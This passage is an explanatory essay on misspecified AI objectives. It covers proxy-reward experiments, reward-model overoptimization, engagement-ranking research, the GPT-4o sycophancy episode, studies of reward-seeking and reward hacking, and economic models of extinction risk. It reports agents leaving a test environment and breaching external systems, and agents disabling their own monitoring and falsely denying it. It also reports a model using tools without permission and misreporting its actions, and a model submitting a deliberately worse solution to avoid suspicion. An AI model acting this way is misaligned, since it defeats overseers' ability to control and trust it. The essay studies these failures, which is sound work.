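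They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried longer training, more precise control and better information, such as more COVID tests.

As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the clearest case, self-driving cars were joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp, which kept the highway clear.

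Invented numbers show how blocking the ramp can raise the average speed but lengthen the average trip. If one car merges with 20 others and all 21 travel at 90 kilometers an hour, the average speed is 90 and a 15-kilometer trip takes everyone 10 minutes. If the car stays on the ramp and the others travel at 100, the average speed rises to 2,000 ÷ 21, or about 95. Those 20 drivers finish the trip in 9 minutes, but if the last one is stuck for two hours, the average trip takes more than 14 minutes.

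Some of the other harms are more debatable. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a crisis. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents one visit for every 4,200 or so units. Many patients and health officials would prefer what the larger networks did. The experiments show that stronger optimization widens the gap between two objectives, but people still have to decide which objective is right.

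The other four proxies caused no such fall. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. In another version, larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training eventually did, so the effect of greater capability can depend on which kind of capability increases.

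Sudden drops are a problem for safety testing because a developer who tests small versions of a system may see no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Each detector they tested performed poorly on at least one task.

Later researchers have reused these simulations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same blocked on-ramp when an agent maximizes average speed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that the traffic, COVID and diabetes proxies all track the true reward under a sensible policy, but that agents trained on them still hack them. A proxy's good record under ordinary behavior is therefore weak evidence that it will keep tracking the true reward once an agent optimizes it. Keeping the agent close to the situations the sensible policy would encounter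 worked better than keeping its individual actions close to that policy's.

### Goodhart's law and the point where optimization stops helping

Economists and managers call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Once people start aiming for a high score on a measure, the score stops being a reliable guide. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models.

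Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against these proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

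They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and optimized models. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The true score R, meaning the large model's score, followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Some sample coefficients show how these work:

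| Method | α | β | d at the peak | True score at the peak | d where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.36 | 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, better proxy | 1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 12.2 |

In the first row, the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, far more than computing power allows in practice. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

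Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so they allowed more optimization and a higher peak in the true score. The size of the language model under training mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and true scores was also about the same, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy more.

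This seems to conflict with the traffic result, but Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so a larger network could learn strategies that a smaller one never found. Gao and colleagues started with models that already wrote competent answers, and measured the amount of optimization separately from the models' size. They tried only two sizes of these models, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

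They used a standard classification to explain why a measure fails. Answer length, which raters often associate with quality, can illustrate all four types:

- **Regressional:** the score includes random error, so the top-scoring answers are partly lucky.
- **Extremal:** longer answers are better within the usual range, but not at ten pages.
- **Causal:** informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
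- **Adversarial:** the system deliberately manipulates the measure.

Random error alone need not make higher-scoring answers worse. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better in quality. Choosing higher scores therefore still improves quality, but by half as much as the score rises. For this reason, Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall mainly to the extremal type.

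The result changes if very large errors are more common than a bell curve would predict. *Take Goodhart Seriously*, a 2025 paper, explains that as errors become more extreme relative to real differences in quality, further optimization first becomes useless, then harmful and in some cases catastrophic. The highest scores then go to the largest errors. Earlier proofs usually assumed that the errors were independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found the same kind of effect when extreme values were rare in both the errors and the goal.

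Newer work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the maximum gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the maximum gain by only about 40 percent. Doubling the maximum gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.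 A developer can make stronger optimization safe by collecting more data, but the amount needed rises very steeply.

Collecting data in rounds may be more efficient. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the reward model k times during optimization adds β × d × log k to the final score. For the second row of the table, four rounds would add about 1.9 to a peak of 1.36. This gain fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about people who keep updating the proxy.

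### What engagement ranking does to people

Russell's main real-world example is the social media feed. In *Human Compatible*, he argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing its users to make their clicks easier to predict. Since people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he thinks such an algorithm would push users toward the extremes.

There is good evidence that engagement ranking selects material that people wouldn't choose for themselves. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets in each user's algorithmic feed with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, enough to move a typical tweet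 to about the 68th percentile. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall but rated its political tweets lower.

Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, largely by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect proxy too.

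Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter). Posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. According to the article, the algorithm drifts further from what users care about as it gets better at reading their behavior. This would support Russell's claim about capability, but the study compared an algorithmic feed with a feed of followed accounts, not a smarter algorithm with a simpler one.

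It is less clear whether such feeds have a lasting effect on people. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a 2023 study of the 2020 US election, reduced the posts that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other side, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims. Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and, according to Milli and colleagues, also found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

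A more targeted experiment did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic views. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

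People who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. However, the confidence intervals barely exclude zero. The final survey was also only a day after the experiment, so the effect may not have lasted.

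These results are compatible because the Facebook experiment changed which sources people saw, while the X experiment changed how much hostility they saw. The X experiment supports the idea that a feed can change its users, but not that it has to promote hostility to keep them engaged, since neither change had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts in general got more than other posts.

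None of these field experiments tested whether feeds make people more predictable, the central part of Russell's argument. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, a Berkeley-led team that included Russell concluded that some recommender systems can manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and mood. That makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it explains what happened on Facebook or X.

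Experiments on individual users can also miss effects on society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reports that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention. People in both the treatment and control groups see those posts, so comparing the groups would not reveal the harm.

### Severity, frequency and reach

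Russell and Norvig wrote that the consequences of a wrong objective become more negative as the system becomes more intelligent. The theory and experiments suggest that more optimization of a flawed proxy often helps at first and does harm past some point. Their claim describes what happens after that point. A better proxy delays the harm, so a system can become more capable without becoming more harmful if its objective improves quickly enough. Catastrophic outcomes appear only in the theorems, and the worst results in the experiments were traffic jams, higher bills and bad answers.

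The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack their tests more often. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger coding models do so less, though all of them still do it sometimes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a setting where hacking appears only above a certain model size and then increases. A more capable model may be better at both understanding the task and finding the loophole. Which matters more seems to depend on the test.

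The most direct evidence on reach comes from Twitter's own randomized tests, which Milli and colleagues cite. People spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so success at optimizing the proxy also gave the algorithm more opportunity to influence them. It is still unknown how much that influence would grow with a better ranking algorithm, because the field experiments changed what people saw but not the algorithm's capability.

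## From 2023: wrong objectives in language models and agents

The drivers stuck on the on-ramp were simulated, but chatbots exposed the public to the same kind of flaw. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so a small change in what the company rewarded could affect many conversations at once.

### An update that flattered its users

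OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, using an additional signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favor answers that agree with the user.

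A reward signal doesn't have to be useless to cause trouble. It only needs too much weight. In this invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the buttons give them 5 and 9:

| Weight on the buttons | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favors flattery once the buttons carry more than a third of the weight. OpenAI's early assessment was similar but involved more causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The new model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

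The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so OpenAI was checking the model against much the same proxy that the training had just begun to reward. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

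The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A wrong objective is the best explanation for the episode, and OpenAI itself gave that explanation. But the episode supports only part of the risks-and-benefits argument. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model flattered people because it had become more capable. The company had changed the proxy, and a huge audience multiplied the effect. Russell and Norvig's warning that makers cannot simply reset a deployed system also didn't apply, because OpenAI controlled the model and withdrew it within days, though it could not undo the effects of any advice people had already followed.

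### Erratic failures and consistent ones

GPT-4o's flattery was a consistent fault, as one would expect from a system optimizing the wrong thing. Language models also fail in ways that serve no goal, such as getting a question wrong and then answering it correctly on the next attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the share of each kind of failure and whether it changes as models improve.

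They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A thermostat that should keep a room at 20 degrees but always keeps it at 23 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that sets the room to 17 or 23 at random has no bias and a variance of 9. The two are equally inaccurate, but only the first behaves as though it had a different goal. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first thermostat and 1 for the second.

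The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In most tests they collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, a larger share of a model's errors were erratic when it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Part of this may be because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

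Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. By this definition, a model can become more erratic even when its bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error drops from 12 to 3, but variance's share of the error rises from one-third to two-thirds.

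In a more artificial test, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The risks-and-benefits argument is about a different problem, in which a machine is very good at pursuing the wrong objective.

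Averaging four independent answers reduces scatter, giving a quarter of the variance of a single answer. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email can't average that action with three alternatives, so Hägele and colleagues expect some future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents. They think steady pursuit of an unwanted goal is less likely.

The researchers limit that forecast in their own discussion. They believe their tasks had no meaningful flaw in the objective, because the answers scored as correct were correct and passing the programming tests was the goal. When developers train a model on a badly specified reward, part of the bias comes from the reward itself and will not shrink as the model gets better at pursuing it. Suppose this part adds a fixed 1 to squared bias, and variance falls from 4 to 2 to 1 as models improve. The erratic share of the error then falls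 from 80 percent to 67 percent to 50 percent, and the share due to the wrong objective grows. The experiments show that many failures have nothing to do with a wrong objective, but they don't test capable models that have one.

### Models that side with the grader

Developers now train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. A model can do well by learning either to solve the tasks or to work out what the grader will accept. Both approaches produce the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them.

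Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model is following its grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader liked a certain way of writing code and the company's leadership disliked it. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader is supposed to like, the model is following the grader.

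The researchers included a second authority because, in early trials that described only one authority's taste, models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model might then please the grader only because it expected users to be pleased too. Making the preferences conflict rules this out. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize it as a test.

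They first checked the method on three models, each deliberately trained to please a different target: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attributed this to weak training, which is plausible, but it means the method can make a model look more devoted to its grader than its makers intended.

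They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, models from the later stages sided with the grader more than those from the earlier stages did. Their behavior changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and European law.

In one test of honesty, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task.

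| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the documents had the grader rewarding task completion | Broke it when they had the grader rewarding honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the company's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. For their coding results, Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in log-odds, because a rate close to 0 or 100 percent cannot go much lower or higher. The log-odds of a rate R is ln(R ÷ (1 − R)). By this measure, the late model's gap is ln(0.87 ÷ 0.13) − ln(0.09 ÷ 0.91), or about 4.2, and the early model's is about 0.75. The late model also had the larger gap in a second test, which gave it an incentive to falsify a regulatory report.

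The documents didn't teach the late model to lie, since it had already broken the promise at a rate of about 87 percent before it saw any of them. The documents in which the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. This is encouraging in one way, but that kind of honesty depends on the model expecting someone to reward it.

The evidence that more training produces more reward-seeking is good but not uniform. Reward-seeking clearly rose on two of the four main coding tests, but results on the other two were mixed, and the researchers don't know why. In December 2026, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, made a first attempt to find the effect elsewhere and did not find it. The project applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo's training may have been too short or too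 narrow to produce the effect, or the o3 result may depend on something particular to OpenAI's methods. One course project can't settle which, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

### From one exploit to a general habit

Reward hacking is a more serious problem if it spreads beyond the task where the model learned it. If a coding model only skips difficult tests, its developers can fix the tests. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments, including some that Anthropic published in November 2025, as evidence that reward hacking does spread. In these experiments, training models on overt reward hacking increased their misbehavior in situations unlike the training. Developers can partly remedy this by telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that the rewarded behavior no longer conflicts with the instructions.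 Højmark and colleagues note that this training can still generalize in unwanted ways.

Their own data are consistent with this. They compared two open models with versions that other researchers had trained to reward hack. The training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The style was a choice between two ways of building a list and had nothing to do with cheating, so the training had changed something broader than the use of a particular trick, though by very different amounts in the two models.

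*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training games with built-in loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its own reward and one where it evaluated itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework for studying questions such as why training would favor a general habit over many small tricks. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it against real training runs. Variety in the training may be one such pressure. In an earlier toy model, described in the LessWrong post *Physics of RL*, more varied training made reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking became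 dominant by the end of training even when it was very rare at the start.

A rough calculation shows why this could happen. If 1,000 rounds of training are divided equally among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in 100 rounds. With 100 kinds of task, that falls to 10 rounds. But the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds, however many kinds of task there are.

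Doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, so variety should favor it for the same reason, but the grader's mistakes give reward-seeking an advantage. If the grader agrees with the developer on 98 percent of tasks, both strategies score equally well on those, and the reward-seeker scores higher on the other 2 percent. Training on a wider range of situations, the usual remedy for a narrow proxy, is therefore less reliable than it sounds. Fixing the graders reduces the advantage directly. But even with a perfect grader, a model that behaved well only to get a high score would still pass, and its training wouldn't show what it would do without such a grader.

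### Agents that went beyond their tasks

A chatbot with a bad objective can give bad advice, while an agent with access to a computer can act on its own. In 2026, several of OpenAI's agents took actions that nobody had authorized.

The most serious known case occurred in July, during an evaluation of the hacking ability of an agent running on a combination of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual restrictions to see what they could do. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, recounts that the agent left a supposedly isolated environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After further testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

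This looks much like Russell and Norvig's chess machine, which pursues victory by acting beyond the board. The agent had a narrow goal, enough skill to leave the test, and apparently no penalty in its objective large enough to keep it there. But the reduced restrictions and faulty isolation were also causes. If either had been fixed, the agent might have done no damage with the same objective.

Less is known about the Australian case. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. Without evidence of what the agent was trying to do, a wrong objective, such as finishing the task and nothing else, is only one possible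 explanation. The agent could also have misunderstood which systems it was allowed to use, or made an erratic mistake of the kind Hägele and colleagues measured.

OpenAI has published many more cases, 19 of them by mid-October according to Fortune (October 2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. Days later it added two in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behavior. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence would still involve a wrong objective, because an agent that pushes on with its task to the detriment of the people supervising it is giving the task too much weight. That explains the false denial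 less easily, unless training had also rewarded reports that sounded good.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complicated tasks with less supervision, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

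GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, one of staying within the scope of its assignment and one of reporting its work honestly, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission and misreported which actions it had taken.

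Training could be expected to produce both faults if it rewarded finished tasks and favorable reports, and if the graders could not always tell whether the work or the report was sound. A week earlier, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools, so it evidently saw a problem in that part of the training. But the news reports don't identify a cause, and greater autonomy by itself gives a model more chances to exceed its instructions.

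If a model oversteps in the same direction each time it repeats a task, and stops when it learns that the grader penalizes overstepping, its objective is probably the cause. If it oversteps at random, the objective is a less likely cause. Hägele and colleagues' method can test whether the overstepping is consistent, and Højmark and colleagues' method can test whether it stops when the model learns that the grader penalizes it. Public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't include either kind of result.

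The cancellation is also evidence that testing can catch such faults. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. This time it had evaluations for the relevant behavior, and it canceled the launch because of them.

### Whether newer models fail less

Misbehavior has both fallen and risen across successive OpenAI models. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating among public models that the independent evaluator METR had tested in one standard setup. OpenAI found that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. GPT-6.1 Astra then got worse at staying within scope. This sequence fits neither a steady rise in misbehavior with capability nor steady progress in safety.

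An agent can become more reliable per action and still overstep in a larger share of its tasks if those tasks get longer. An agent that oversteps once in 10,000 actions will do so in about 0.1 percent of tasks with 10 actions. If its successer is twice as reliable but takes on tasks with 1,000 actions, it will overstep in nearly 5 percent of them. Developers build more capable agents so that people can give them longer tasks.

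Good test results have also become harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 recognized that a conflict between users and a grader was a test and sided with the users. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In both cases the visible behavior was better than the reasoning behind it, so some of the measured improvement may come from models getting better at being tested. Reading the reasoning is one defense, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best-behaved model at the time was also harder to monitor through what it wrote.

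It is clearer that the worst failures have become graver. In 2025 the leading example was a flattering chatbot, which could hurt a vulnerable person, but only through what people chose to do with its answers. A year later, agents were breaking into the systems of companies and governments, made capable of this by their greater skill and the access people gave them. The claim that the newest models fail "less often but more gravely" is therefore about half established. They have become capable of graver failures, but the evidence that they fail less often comes largely from their developers' own tests, one of which led OpenAI to cancel a model.

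## 2023 to 2025: how much extinction risk would the benefits justify?

None of the failures described so far threatened humanity as a whole. If a future system might, someone would have to decide how much risk its benefits would justify. Russell's $13.5 quadrillion estimate covers only the benefits, so it isn't enough to make that decision. Economists already had methods for weighing money against the risk of death, and in 2023 they began applying them to AI.

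### When to stop a dangerous machine

The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out the simplest version of the trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). In his model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g while it runs, but each year of running it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors' consumption stays constant forever.

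If consumption starts at c₀, survivors end up with c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Expected welfare is therefore proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and death has a utility of zero. Running the AI slightly longer lowers the first factor at a rate δ and raises the second at a rate g × c × u′(c) ÷ u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. It pays to continue until the two rates are equal, which gives the rule

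u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones starts from a typical American value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

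If AI brings 10 percent yearly growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the right side of the rule, growth divided by risk, is 10. That is more than 6, today's value of a year of life in years of consumption, so it is worth starting to use AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra money, so the value of a year of life rises. Society should stop when that value reaches ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side is only 5, and society shouldn't start. With 10 percent growth, starting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent.

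Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", which matters because the best policy is so sensitive to them.

### Why more money eventually stops helping

The other crucial input is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with relative risk aversion. When it is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility can never exceed a fixed limit, however much consumption grows.

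The table shows utility when today's average consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

| Consumption | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.00 | 6.50 |

With a risk aversion of 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the maximum utility that consumption could give them. It would make little sense to risk most of that for a chance at the last seventh.

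This has a large effect on the stopping rule. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), so it reaches 10 only when ln(c) = 4 and consumption has grown about 55-fold. With a risk aversion of 2, it is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by just 57 percent. At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the results are:

| Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
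|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The same person could therefore approve a one-in-three chance of extinction or reject anything above a few percent, depending on a number most people have never thought about.

Jones also notes that rich and poor people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Under the formula 7c − 1, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. Offered 10 percent growth, the first person would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent and the second only below about 0.8 percent, a difference that a calculation for the average person does not show.

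### Longer lives change the answer

In Jones's first model, stopping the AI also stops all growth. The second model is more realistic. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, society faces a single risk of extinction at the start and, if it survives, grows faster forever. Jones calculated the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which using the AI still raises expected welfare. Calculating this cutoff doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk, but applying it to a decision would.

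| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In what economists call a singularity, consumption becomes infinite immediately. With a risk aversion of 3, even that would justify an extinction risk of only 2.6 percent. The figure is this low partly because utility has a ceiling, and partly because ordinary growth would bring people close to that ceiling anyway, so AI mainly gets them there sooner.

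Halving mortality matters far more, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones explains that lives saved and lives risked are "in the same units". Extra money adds less and less utility as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction. Suppose an AI adds half a percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction and takes half a point off the yearly risk of dying from disease. Each person's chance of surviving the year is unchanged, so any growth is a pure gain.

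Jones's model discounts future welfare at an effective rate of 2 percent a year, which combines impatience, births and deaths. At that rate, one unit of utility a year forever is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5 percent and raises the value to about 66.7. Giving up a certain 50 for a chance at 66.7 is worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is below 25 percent. Most of the 29 percent cutoff therefore comes from medicine, not growth. If AI made people rich without making them live longer, or if the same medical progress were possible without the dangerous AI, the cutoff would fall back to about 5 percent.

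### Caring more about the future

In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk of extinction if AI leaves mortality unchanged. With a singularity and a risk aversion of 2, lowering the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. As the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because extinction would destroy an endless future, while the singularity would only make that future start sooner.

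If AI halves mortality, by contrast, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. The effective rate is still 0.55 percent without AI, but only 0.05 percent with it. One unit of utility a year is then worth about 182 without AI and 2,000 with it, so even a 10 percent chance of 2,000 is better than a certain 182.

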